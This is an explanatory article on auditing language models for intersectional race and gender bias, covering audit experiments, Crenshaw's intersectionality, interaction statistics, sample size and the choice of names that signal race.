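# Intersectional bias audits of language models: how gender changes racial bias when models evaluate people

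## What does it mean for gender to change racial bias?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to interpret and produce language. Organisations increasingly use such models to judge people. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) mentions uses that range from ranking job applicants to answering patients' medical questions, and *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) adds decisions in criminal justice. A bias audit tests whether a model's judgement of a person changes when only the person's apparent race or gender changes. An intersectional bias audit varies race and gender together, and tests whether the difference in treatment between, say, Black and White applicants is the same for women as for men. If it differs, gender changes racial bias, or "moderates" it in statistical terms.

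Hiring is the standard example. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) cites estimates that 98.4% of Fortune 500 companies use AI somewhere in hiring, and that the share among other companies would grow from 51% to 68% by the end of 2025. Those figures cover all kinds of AI. Language models are used in résumé screening, where software narrows a large pool of applicants to the few who look most suitable. In Wilson and Caliskan's simulation, the model converts a job description and every résumé into lists of numbers, measures how close each résumé is to the job description, and keeps the closest 10%. Other systems ask a chat model for a score, a ranking or a yes or no. Both methods produce an outcome for each applicant, which an auditor can average by group.

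### The audit experiment

The basic audit design is older than language models. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether American employers treat Black and White applicants differently. Ordinary employment data could not answer this, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not, and those things might explain any gap in outcomes. Earlier researchers had sent matched pairs of actors to real interviews, but no two people are alike in everything except race, and the actors knew the purpose of the study.

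Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. Most advertisements received four, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, a random draw gave one résumé a distinctively Black name (Lakisha Washington, Jamal Jones) and the other a distinctively White one (Emily Walsh, Greg Baker). The researchers used Massachusetts birth certificates to find first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which many people did not read as Black. Because names were assigned at random, the two sets of résumés were equally good on average, and a difference in callbacks had to come from the names. Résumés with White names received callbacks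 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names.

Experiments on language models use the same logic with tighter control. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer four different résumés and rely on averages, because an employer would notice the same résumé under four names. A model can read the same résumé any number of times with no memory of earlier readings. Wilson and Caliskan gave each of their 554 résumés 80 different names and compared the results. A pronoun, a stated label or a dialect can be used instead of a name, and all of these are called identity signals. The experiments vary the signal, not race itself. Bertrand and Mullainathan warned that some employers may overlook a name or not infer race from it, and that people with distinctive names do not represent all Black Americans.

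Setting 9.65% against 6.45% makes a single-attribute audit: all White names on one side, all Black names on the other, men and women together.

### Crenshaw and the General Motors case

A 1970s lawsuit shows what such a comparison can miss. Five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs at its assembly plant in St. Louis. According to the appeal opinion, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, 1977), the plant had employed only one Black woman before 1970, as a janitor. It had employed other women in the cushion room, where workers made car seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. By late 1973, 155 of the plant's roughly 8,500 workers were Black women, nearly all of whom had been hired that year. When a recession came in January 1974, General Motors laid off more than 2,000 people under a "last hired, first fired"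 rule, including every Black woman at the plant except the janitor.

The trial court considered the sex and race claims separately. It reasoned that General Motors had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, so the seniority rule did not carry forward past discrimination against women. It wanted the plaintiffs to pursue the race claim by joining a separate lawsuit against the company. It refused to combine the two claims because, in its view, that would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had never intended. The appeal judges did not "subscribe entirely" to this reasoning, but they upheld part of the result on other grounds.

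When Black women accused General Motors of sex discrimination, the White women it had hired earlier counted as evidence against the claim. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the case as a leading example in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the article that introduced the term intersectionality. She argued that courts judged sex discrimination by what happened to White women and race discrimination by what happened to Black men, so the law protected Black women only as far as their experience matched that of one group or the other.

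Crenshaw describes four kinds of discrimination against Black women. Sometimes they face the discrimination that White women face, and sometimes the discrimination that Black men face. Often they face both at once, which Crenshaw calls "double-discrimination". And sometimes they face discrimination as Black women, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". For measuring bias, the important distinction is between the last two, because double discrimination is the sum of two harms and discrimination against Black women as such is not. Determining which of the two happened in St. Louis would require hiring figures for Black women, White women, Black men and White men.

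The law has since changed, but unevenly. Wilson and Caliskan cite *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994), in which a federal appeals court accepted that discrimination can be based on a combination of race and gender rather than on either alone, and later rulings that applied that principle inconsistently. In September 2024, California became the first state to recognize intersectional discrimination in its statutes.

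### Four groups and one number

Suppose an auditor has a model score the same résumés from 0 to 100 under four kinds of name, and the average scores, with made-up numbers, come out like this:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Black | 62 | 70 | 66 |
| Race gap (Black − White) | −10 | −2 | −6 |

The race gap among men is 62 − 72 = −10. Among women it is 70 − 72 = −2. The main effect of race is the average of the two, −6. The main effect of gender comes from the columns in the same way: women average 71 and men 67, so it is +4. The interaction is the difference between the two race gaps:

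(Black women − White women) − (Black men − White men) = (−2) − (−10) = +8

Starting from White men, who score 72, gives the same number. Among men, a Black name lowers the score by 10 points, and among White applicants, a woman's name changes nothing. If those two effects simply added up, Black women would score 72 − 10 + 0 = 62, which is the additive prediction. They score 70, so the departure is +8. A plus sign means that Black women do better than the additive prediction, and a minus sign means that they do worse. The plus sign does not mean that the model favours Black women, since they still score below White women in this table.

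Audits calculate this change differently, so a reader has to check the method before comparing their figures. The calculation above uses White men as the baseline. Rahul and colleagues instead add the separate shifts for a group's attributes to the overall average, then measure how far the group's result is from that sum. In a balanced two-by-two table, their method gives exactly a quarter of the figure, here 2 instead of 8.

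Here is the same model beside two others, again with invented scores:

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Race gap, men | Race gap, women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: no interaction | 70 | 64 | 74 | 68 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Model B: larger gap among men | 72 | 62 | 72 | 70 | −10 | −2 | +8 |
| Model C: gap reverses | 74 | 60 | 70 | 72 | −14 | +2 | +16 |

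In all three models, White applicants average 72 and Black applicants 66, while men average 67 and women 71. An auditor who compared race and gender separately could not tell the models apart. Model A has both a racial bias and a gender bias, but its race gap is the same for men and women. Model B scores Black applicants of both genders lower than White applicants, but the gap is five times as large for men. Model C scores Black men lower than White men and Black women slightly higher than White women, so its average race gap of −6 is wrong for both genders.

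The formula can also start from gender. In model B, women outscore men by 8 among Black applicants and by 0 among White applicants, so the difference is again 8. The two results always match because (Black women − Black men) − (White women − White men) contains the same four scores with the same signs as the formula that starts from race. "Gender moderates race" and "race moderates gender" therefore describe the same quantity, and no experiment could support one and refute the other. However, the race gap can reverse between men and women without the gender gap reversing between races. If White men scored 50, Black men 46, White women 60 and Black women 64, Black applicants would score 4 lower than White applicants among men and 4 higher among women, but women would outscore men in both races.

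Reversals matter for another reason. The review *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) separates quantitative interactions, in which an effect changes size, from qualitative ones, in which it changes direction. A change of measuring scale can always remove the first kind and can never remove the second. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates show how little it takes:

| | White names | Black names | Gap in points | White rate ÷ Black rate |
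|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, all jobs | 9.89% | 6.63% | −3.26 | 1.49 |
| Women, sales jobs | 8.37% | 6.83% | −1.54 | 1.22 |
| Men (nearly all sales jobs) | 8.87% | 5.83% | −3.04 | 1.52 |

The race gap across all jobs is slightly larger among women when measured in percentage points, but slightly larger among men when measured as a ratio.

The job mix affects the interaction more than the scale does. Bertrand and Mullainathan used men's names almost entirely for sales jobs, but used women's names for sales, clerical and administrative jobs. Comparing all the women with all the men gives an interaction of −0.2 points, while comparing only the women in sales with the men gives +1.5. The published counts imply a standard error (the usual measure of chance variation) of roughly two points for each figure, so neither differs reliably from zero. The overall race gap of 3.2 points has a standard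 error of only about 0.8. An experiment large enough to establish a race gap can therefore be much too small to show whether gender changes it.

Crenshaw describes the same difficulty in a legal case. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the judges limited a Black woman's statistical evidence to Black women they considered qualified, which left a sample too small to prove discrimination.

### Statistical and structural intersectionality

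Crenshaw (1989) argues that courts, feminist theory and antiracist politics all treat race and sex as separate matters, and so design their remedies for people who have only one disadvantage. In *Intersectionality in quantitative research*, Bauer, Churchill and colleagues (2021) describe intersectionality as a theoretical framework based on the premise that several social positions jointly shape human experience. They note that quantitative researchers adopted it later than qualitative researchers did. In this wider, structural sense, intersectionality concerns institutions, the power behind them and what it is like to live under them, as well as whether the combined effect of race and sex differs from the sum of their separate effects.

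The General Motors layoffs show how much the two senses can differ. The company applied one seniority rule to everybody, without mentioning race or sex. Black women lost their jobs under it because the plant had hired almost none of them before 1970. Suppose a language model had screened the plaintiffs' applications in 1973 and had scored them exactly as it scored White men with the same résumés. An audit experiment would have found the same average score for all four groups, and the layoffs of January 1974 would still have gone ahead. Such an experiment holds everything equal except the identity signal, so the comparison excludes any effect of earlier discrimination on a person's work history or date of hire.

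People who run these audits often acknowledge that their methods do not capture all of intersectionality theory. Boufaied and colleagues write that comparing groups by combined attributes captures only a narrower, measurable part of it, and Rahul and colleagues call their additive test "a working definition rather than the theory's own". Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) criticize the whole field in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*. They reviewed 30 AI fairness papers that invoke intersectionality and found that researchers overwhelmingly reduced it to fairness metrics over demographic subgroups. Few discussed social context, and those who mentioned power mostly discussed it within the process of building AI. Ovalle and colleagues do not reject subgroup comparisons, but they also want researchers to ask how the inequality arose and to work with the people it harms.

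Audit experiments on language models test only the statistical claim, and their results are weaker evidence about the structural claim than the shared name suggests. Even if the interaction is zero, Black women can fare worst of the four groups because they receive separate penalties for race and gender. Crenshaw wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", which predicts extra harm to Black women. But a model that penalised Black men and spared Black women would also show an interaction, with the opposite sign.

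## How can an interaction be told apart from two biases added together?

Suppose a model's average score for the same résumés is 70 under White men's names, 64 under Black men's, 67 under White women's and 61 under Black women's. A Black name lowers the score by 6 and a woman's name lowers it by 3, so adding the two biases predicts the 61 that Black women receive. The scores therefore show no further bias against Black women, though an auditor might report one because their score is the lowest.

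Two separate penalties always make a combination of attributes fare worse than each attribute alone, so faring worse is not enough to call the combination intersectional. Rahul and colleagues describe this criterion as common in audits of language models. One of their examples is *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), which gave four models profiles of Indian and American students and compared the complexity of the models' explanations. The Indian profiles combined caste, income, language of instruction and location. A student penalized separately for caste and income is worse off than a student penalized for only one, and an audit should report that, but the comparison cannot show that caste changes the effect of income.

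### Why addition alone meets the criterion

The error is harder to see when a model gives several ratings instead of one. In Rahul and colleagues' example, a model rates how anxious and how depressed people are, and the reference person is a Hindu man. The model rates a woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim 4 points higher on depression. If the two shifts add up, a Muslim woman is 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression, so her distance from the reference is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Because 5 is larger than either single shift, Muslim women count as an intersectional case under the criterion, even though their ratings are exactly the sum of the two shifts.

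Rahul and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 gives the general rule. Let u and v be the shifts of two attributes from the population average, with one number for each rating scale. ‖u‖ is the length of a shift. The product u·v, found by multiplying the two shifts scale by scale and adding the results, is positive when they point broadly the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. If there is no interaction, the combination lies farther out than each attribute alone if and only if

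u·v > −½ min(‖u‖², ‖v‖²)

Two attributes that merely add up will meet the criterion unless their shifts oppose each other strongly enough. If u is the longer shift and v the shorter, the combination lies at distance ‖u + v‖, which has to exceed ‖u‖. Squaring both distances gives ‖u + v‖² − ‖u‖² = ‖v‖² + 2u·v, which is positive exactly when u·v > −½‖v‖². In the example, u·v is 0 and the threshold is −4.5. When the shifts are equally long, the criterion is met at any angle below 120 degrees. A single hiring score can only move up or down, so two penalties always meet the criterion, while a penalty and a bonus never do.

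The criterion therefore also misses real interactions. Suppose being a woman raises the anxiety rating by 3 points and being Muslim lowers it by 4. Addition predicts a change of −1 for Muslim women. If the actual change is −2.5, the interaction is −1.5 points, but the criterion misses it because −2.5 is closer to zero than −4. It can miss an interaction in the same way when a hiring model favours women and penalises Black applicants, because those effects also have opposite signs.

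Significance tests do not solve this problem if they test the wrong hypothesis. According to Rahul and colleagues, the commonly used tests all start from the hypothesis that identity has no effect. In one version, the auditor shuffles the identity labels among the people many times and checks whether the real result exceeds most of the shuffled ones. Shuffling removes the two separate biases along with any interaction, so the real result can exceed most of the shuffled ones just because each attribute has its own effect.

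### Measuring the departure from addition

Rahul and colleagues use a different comparison and a different test. Their data are models' judgements of 10,000 invented Indian people, who differ in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion, and caste or community. The study does not use US racial categories. Each description places the person in an everyday scene, such as a queue at a public office, and the model rates the person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression, for example "This person is the life of the party". The analysis has four steps.

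The researchers begin with a regression that gives every value of every attribute its own effect and has no interaction terms:

predicted answer = constant + gender + age + orientation + class + religion + caste

The analysis includes all six attributes because the effect of poverty would otherwise look like an interaction in a group that happened to contain many poor people.

Next, they subtract each prediction from the model's actual answer to get a residual. For each pair of values, such as "transgender person" and "queer", they average the residuals of everyone with both and measure how far that average is from zero across all the ratings. If the effects of the two values simply add together, the distance is close to zero, regardless of the direction of each bias.

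Then they work out how large this distance can get by chance. They keep each person's prediction, flip the sign of the person's residual at random, and add the two back together. Suppose an interaction has raised the answers of 100 people by 2 points each. The flips turn about half of those increases into 2-point decreases, so they roughly cancel. The predictions still contain the separate effects of gender, caste and the other attributes, and the random noise keeps its size. The researchers create 2,000 such datasets and refit the regression to each. The approach goes back to the statisticians Freedman and Lane, and *Permutation inference for the general linear model* recommends it after comparing alternatives. Flipping signs is valid only if the residuals are independent of one another and as likely to be positive as negative.

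The last step corrects for the number of tests. Rahul and colleagues examine 738 pairs of values. At the usual 5% level, that many tests would produce about 37 false positives even if no interactions existed. They therefore adjust each distance for group size, record the largest adjusted distance in each of the 2,000 datasets, and flag a real group only if its adjusted distance exceeds 95% of those maximums. This aims for a 5% chance of even one false flag in the entire search.

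Smaller audits have the same problem. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested whether race and gender interact in chatbots' ratings of résumés, and reported interactions for two versions of Gemini (p = 0.023 and p = 0.029). The study covered at least 13 chatbot versions. Even if race and gender never interacted, 13 independent tests would give at least one p-value below 0.05 about half the time. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which would lower the threshold to about 0.004, and neither result would be significant. The study labels these tests exploratory.

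A milder option is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) applied it separately to each combination of model, attribute pair and outcome. Nearly all the significant interactions came from two models. A Llama model had five, three of them between race and gender, and Qwen3-14B had six, all between race and age.

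### False alarms and missed interactions

Nobody knows in advance which interactions a real model has, so Rahul and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data. They rebuilt real models' answers so that each attribute kept its own effect but no attributes interacted, which meant that any flagged group was a false positive. Across 150 such datasets, the "worse than each alone" criterion, tested against shuffled labels, flagged an average of 66.1 groups per dataset and at least one in every dataset. The new method flagged an average of 0.09 groups per dataset. It flagged at least one group in 8.7% of datasets, somewhat more than the intended 5%.

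The researchers then planted interactions of known size. The new method recovered 84% of them. The old criterion, with shuffled labels, recovered 48%, but only 6% of the groups it flagged really had an interaction. A repaired version that uses the sign-flipped data recovered 32% and raised only 0.03 false flags per dataset, compared with 66.1 for the original. The false alarms therefore come from shuffling the labels, while most of the misses come from the criterion's wrong comparison.

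The size of this advantage may not carry over to hiring. The repaired criterion detected 93% of large interactions that pointed in the same direction as the combined bias, but only 35% of those at right angles to it. An interaction can only raise or lower a single hiring score, so it can't be at right angles to the combined bias. The planted pattern also favoured the new method, because the researchers copied it from groups that the method had already flagged in real answers.

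On the real answers of 13 open models, the old criterion with shuffled labels flagged 7.1% of the 738 groups and the new method flagged 3.0%, or about 52 and 22 groups per model. Only about nine groups per model were on both lists, so the new method also flags groups that the old one missed. Gender identity and sexual orientation formed the strongest pairing in every model. The effects are small. A typical model gives a queer transgender person 0.28 points less on a 21-point anxiety scale than the separate effects of the two labels would predict when added together. The direction of the effect also depends on how the prompts are worded. Ten of the 13 models showed this reduction with the original wording, but only five of 12 did with one rewording and one of 12 with another. In a fresh sample of invented people, about half of the flagged groups were significant again.

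Caste hardly appeared among these results because each caste group contained few people. The researchers therefore took individual descriptions and varied only caste (Brahmin or Dalit) and class (rich or poor working class), in all four combinations. In this audit experiment, 12 of the 13 models showed a clear interaction. A broad search that finds no interaction may have too little data about the group. These findings are useful mainly for their method, since they concern the traits models attribute to people in India, not decisions about them.

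### Regression, MAIHDA and PERMANOVA

An audit of race and gender with a single score needs nothing so elaborate. A regression with an interaction term is enough:

score = b₀ + b₁ × Black + b₂ × Woman + b₃ × Black × Woman

"Black" is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for White applicants, and "Woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. In model B from the previous section, White men score 72, Black men 62, White women 72 and Black women 70. The regression gives b₀ = 72, b₁ = −10, b₂ = 0 and an interaction of b₃ = +8. Here b₁ is the race gap among men, for whom "Woman" is 0, though it is easy to misread as the overall race gap. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) that b₁ becomes the average race gap if both variables take the values −½ and +½ instead. For model B, that changes b₁ to −6 and leaves b₃ at +8.

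Regression becomes unwieldy as the number of attributes grows. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) crosses sex, race, education, income and age to form 384 groups, so a regression with every possible interaction would need 384 coefficients. Many groups also become very small. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) analyses US census data in which the smallest group has 9,216 people when the data are divided by gender, 963 when nationality is added, and 5 when race is added too.

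Evans and colleagues recommend MAIHDA, short for multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy, a method from research on health inequality. It predicts each group's outcome by addition and treats the departures from those predictions as random draws from a normal distribution. It then shrinks each group's observed departure towards zero, by multiplying it by

σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within) / n)

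Here σ²(between) is the variance of the departures across groups, σ²(within) is the variance among individuals in the same group, and n is the group's size. In the tutorial's simulated blood-sugar data, the two variances are 0.80 and 90.27, so a group of 10 people keeps about 8% of its observed departure and a group of 1,000 keeps about 90%. Foulds and colleagues use a similar model to measure the fairness of algorithms.

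MAIHDA also estimates how much of the variance between groups additive effects explain. In the tutorial, they explain 91.4%, which leaves 8.6% for interactions. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) divides the variance of an algorithm's output in a similar way. A small interaction share can still reflect a serious problem. In model B, this division assigns 53% of the variance between the four groups to race, 24% to gender and 24% to the interaction, although the race gap is five times as large among men as among women. A model could also score White men and Black women at 70 and Black men and White women at 60. Race alone and gender alone would then explain none of the variance, and a single-attribute audit would find no bias.

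The drawback of shrinkage is that, with little data, MAIHDA pulls its estimates most of the way back to addition. *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* (Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer, 2022) simulated populations with 192 groups. In small samples, MAIHDA estimated the groups' outcomes more accurately than the other intersectional methods in use, but no more accurately than a regression without any interactions. The regression with every interaction often failed to reach a solution, and in one scenario with 2,000 people it succeeded in only 16.7% of runs. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret MAIHDA. *Understanding unequal ageing* notes that Lizotte and colleagues dispute what its results reveal about intersectional disadvantage, and that Evans and colleagues consider the objection unfounded. This dispute is hardly relevant with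 only two races and two genders, because the four groups contain just one interaction and MAIHDA needs several to estimate how much they vary.

PERMANOVA, or permutational multivariate analysis of variance, tests several outcomes together and asks whether two attributes interact anywhere. It might show that gender identity and sexual orientation interact, but not which combination is responsible. Rahul and colleagues compared it and the other methods on artificial questionnaire answers rounded to whole numbers:

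| Method | Datasets with a false flag | Planted interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahul and colleagues' method | 20.0% | 78.1% | 72% |
| Regression, one question at a time | 100% | 85.9% | 20% |
| The same, with robust standard errors | 99.3% | 58.8% | 20% |
| MAIHDA | 96.7% | 76.0% | 28% |
| PERMANOVA | 73.3% | 72.7% | 2% |

The researchers designed this benchmark themselves, and its conditions are unusually hard for the alternative methods. A regression that tests dozens of questions in hundreds of groups has far more chances to go wrong than one that tests a single score in four groups. On unrounded answers, regression with robust standard errors, which allow the noise to differ between groups, falsely flagged interactions about as rarely as the new method did. When the interaction was confined to one question, this regression found 97% of the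 planted cases, while the new method found 53%.

### Why interactions need more data

Even the right method often has too little data. Suppose an auditor collects N ratings, divided equally among White men, Black men, White women and Black women, and the ratings in each group have standard deviation σ. The race gap compares two averages of N/2 ratings each, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

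The interaction combines four averages of N/4 ratings each, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

That is twice as large. Since standard errors fall with the square root of the sample, an interaction as large as the average race gap takes four times as many ratings to detect. If it is half as large, it takes sixteen times as many. Gelman's follow-up post of the same title (2023) shows how much the answer depends on the size of the interaction. Translated into race gaps that all average −6, his three cases look like this:

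| Race gap, men | Race gap, women | Interaction | Sample needed, compared with the average race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.5 | −4.5 | 3 | 16 times |
| −9 | −3 | 6 | 4 times |
| −12 | 0 | 12 | the same |

An audit just large enough to find the average race gap can therefore find an interaction that confines the whole gap to men, but will usually miss one that makes the gap moderately larger for men. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large as the main effect. If the estimated interaction is significant, it is on average more than three times the true size, because only an exaggerated estimate can pass the threshold.

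Small samples can also make the race gap statistically significant for one gender but not the other without good evidence of an interaction. Suppose the gap is −6 among men and −3 among women, each with a standard error of 2.5. Only the first gap is significant, but this doesn't show that the model penalises Black men and not Black women. The difference between the gaps is 3 points, with a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5, which is well within the range of chance. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists inferring an interaction from such results among the reasons why so many studies seem to find interactions. According to the blog, if a first study used 100 people in two groups, a second study needs 800 in four groups to show, with the same power, that a new condition reduces the original effect by 70%.

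Large samples are easy to collect from language models, and giving the same résumé all four kinds of name removes the noise from differences between résumés. Both steps reduce the standard errors of the race gap and the interaction, but the interaction's standard error is still twice as large if the remaining noise is independent. Individual names within one group can also produce different scores, and testing the same few names more times does not reduce this source of error.

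### Cutoffs, rounding and ratios

An interaction also depends on the scale of the outcome. In model A from the previous section, the race gap is −6 for both genders. Now suppose that scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and that an employer interviews everyone above a cutoff:

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Race gap, men | Race gap, women | Interaction |
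|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70 | 64 | 74 | 68 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Share above 80 | 15.9% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 11.5% | −10.4 | −15.9 | −5.5 |
| Share above 60 | 84.1% | 65.5% | 91.9% | 78.8% | −18.6 | −13.1 | +5.5 |

A bell curve is densest around its average, so a 6-point penalty pushes more people below the cutoff when the cutoff is close to the group's average. The same model's scores, which contain no interaction, therefore produce a larger race gap in interviews among women with a cutoff of 80 and among men with a cutoff of 60. A cutoff can also hide an interaction. If a model gave a single résumé the four scores of model B, the lowest would be 62, and all four versions would pass a cutoff of 60.

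Rounding works like a series of small cutoffs. In Rahul and colleagues' example, a hidden score of 2.2 rounds to 2, and two attributes each add 0.2. A person with one of the attributes has a hidden score of 2.4 and still receives a 2, while a person with both has a hidden score of 2.6 and receives a 3. The effects on the hidden score simply add, yet the rounded answers show an interaction of one point. This affects any audit that asks a chatbot for a whole-number rating. It is also why Rahul and colleagues' own method raised false flags in 20% of the rounded datasets. The figure is 40% under their original plan, which also counted groups in which rounding alone had created a detectable interaction.

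Switching from percentage points to ratios can reverse which gender has the larger race gap, as it did with Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates. It can also remove an interaction. If the interview rates were 40% for White men, 20% for Black men, 20% for White women and 10% for Black women, the race gap would be 20 points among men and 10 among women, but White applicants of either gender would be twice as likely as Black applicants of the same gender to get an interview.

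Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, uses another scale, the logarithm of the odds. Evans and colleagues advise converting its results back into probabilities, which are easier to interpret. Probabilities also suit a hiring audit because applicants experience the decision, not the score or the log-odds. The score can still show whether a disparity arose because the model's treatment of race differed by gender or because the employer's cutoff turned a uniform penalty into an unequal one. If auditors choose the main scale before seeing the results and publish the outcome for all four groups, readers can check whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

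## Could the choice of names produce the result?

Most audits signal race and gender with a name, but a name also suggests other things about a person. Mildred sounds older than Madison, Kareem may suggest that someone is Muslim, and the surname Diallo may suggest a family from West Africa. Names also differ in popularity and in the social class people associate with them. If a model responds to one of these cues, an auditor can mistake its response for racial or gender bias.

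Some of these errors cancel out of an interaction, while others create one. Suppose a model ignores race and gender altogether. It starts everyone at 80 and takes 10 points off anyone whose name suggests a low social class:

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Race gap, men | Race gap, women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names that suggest low class | 10% | 80% | 10% | 20% | | | |
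| Average score | 79 | 72 | 79 | 78 | −7 | −1 | +6 |

The model appears to penalise Black men heavily and Black women hardly at all, but it has responded only to class. The uneven choice of names creates the false interaction: −10 × [(0.2 − 0.1) − (0.8 − 0.1)] = +6. If half the Black names of each gender had suggested a low class, both Black groups would have scored 75. The auditor would have found a false race gap of −4 for both genders, but no interaction. An interaction claim therefore depends on whether the difference in suggested class between Black and White names is the same for men and women.

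### How people and models read names

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 online workers in the United States which race they associated with various first names. The names came from New York birth records, which also list each mother's race and education. About 92% of the boys named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did about 92% of those named Jabari. But 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

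Respondents recognised Black names as Black 91.8% of the time when the names were typically given by the least educated mothers, and 59.5% of the time when they were typically given by the most educated. An auditor who keeps only the most recognisable Black names will therefore tend to pick names from less educated families.

Recognition also differed by gender. Respondents recognised 77.3% of Black men's names and 71.9% of Black women's, while White names showed almost no gender difference. Individual names differed much more. The five least recognised Black names, even with a typically Black surname, were Bria, Sade, Kaylah, Lyric and Jasmine, all used for women. Four of the five best recognised were men's names: DaShawn, Tremayne, Jamal and DaQuan. Suppose a model classifies names as these respondents did and scores everyone it classifies as Black 10 points lower. If it recognises 95%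 of the Black men and 65% of the Black women, the men lose 9.5 points on average and the women 6.5, which looks like an interaction of +3. With Gaddis's overall averages, the error would be only about half a point.

The evidence on class is less settled. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) collected ratings of 1,000 full names from 11,530 people, who associated Black and Hispanic names with less education, lower incomes and a lower social class. Stating a person's degree considerably reduced the gap between Black and White names only when the degree came from an Ivy League university, and even that did not close it. Identical résumés may therefore still give different impressions of class. However, Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from names, and Butler and Homola,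 in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, defended the method after testing it with many aliases and public records. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that their surveys prompted people to think about class, which employers may not do on their own.

Models may not associate names with the same traits as people do. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, asked four models what its names suggested. All four identified the intended race every time, but they disagreed about class: one rated 93% of the Black names as lower status, while Qwen rated none of them that way. Llama classified people with Hispanic names as foreign-born 70% of the time, and Qwen did so every time. *AgentFairBench* therefore does not interpret its Hispanic results as effects of race. Auditors need to ask both people and the model being tested what the names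 suggest. This check is still imperfect, because a model may associate a name with different traits when it appears in a full résumé.

### How audits choose names

Gaddis found 89 studies since 1970 that used names to signal race. Fewer than one in five tested how people interpreted the names, and more than a third reused either Bertrand and Mullainathan's names or one other published list.

Audits of language models vary just as widely in how they choose and check names. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which tests how models judge company founders, took its 36 names from ChatGPT and did not check how people or other models read them. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used a validated database described in *Signaling race, ethnicity, and gender with names* (2023). The database includes ratings of 336 first names on 26 personal and social characteristics, and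 those ratings vary widely even among names of the same race and gender. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of AI housing recommendations, compared its names with Gaddis's data on mothers' education and found that 11 of the 18 names in one group were in the top quarter for their race on that measure, compared with none of the 14 in the other group.

Crabtree and colleagues describe two positions on whether to remove class differences between names. One is that if people associate being Black with being poor, that association may be part of how racial discrimination works, so matching names on class would remove some of the discrimination from the measurement. The other is that a researcher who wants to measure the effect of race alone needs names matched on class. Under either position, a study of the interaction between race and gender must apply the same rule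 to men's and women's names. The first position calls for names that represent each of the four race and gender groups as they are, and the second for names that match on class across all four. Neither justifies comparing DaQuan with Jake among men and Nia with Claire among women.

### Names are a sample

Even well-matched names can receive different scores, so an auditor has to treat them as a sample of the many names that people in each group have. Suppose an audit scores 4,000 résumés under twenty names, with five names in each of four groups and 200 résumés per name. Scores under the same name have a standard deviation of σ = 10. The names also have different average scores, which vary within each group with a standard deviation of τ = 2. For a group with k names and n résumés, the standard error of the average is

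√(τ²/k + σ²/n) = √(4/5 + 100/1,000) ≈ 0.95

The 1,000 résumés give no more information about the group than about 116 independent résumés would. An auditor who treated all 1,000 as independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.32 for the group's average. The interaction combines four such averages, which doubles the correct standard error to 1.90 and the mistaken one to 0.64. With the mistaken one, an interaction of 2 points would look like strong evidence, although chance could easily produce it.

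| Names per group | Résumés per group | Standard error of the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 1.80 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.85 |

Ten times as many résumés barely help, whereas ten times as many names reduce the standard error by more than half.

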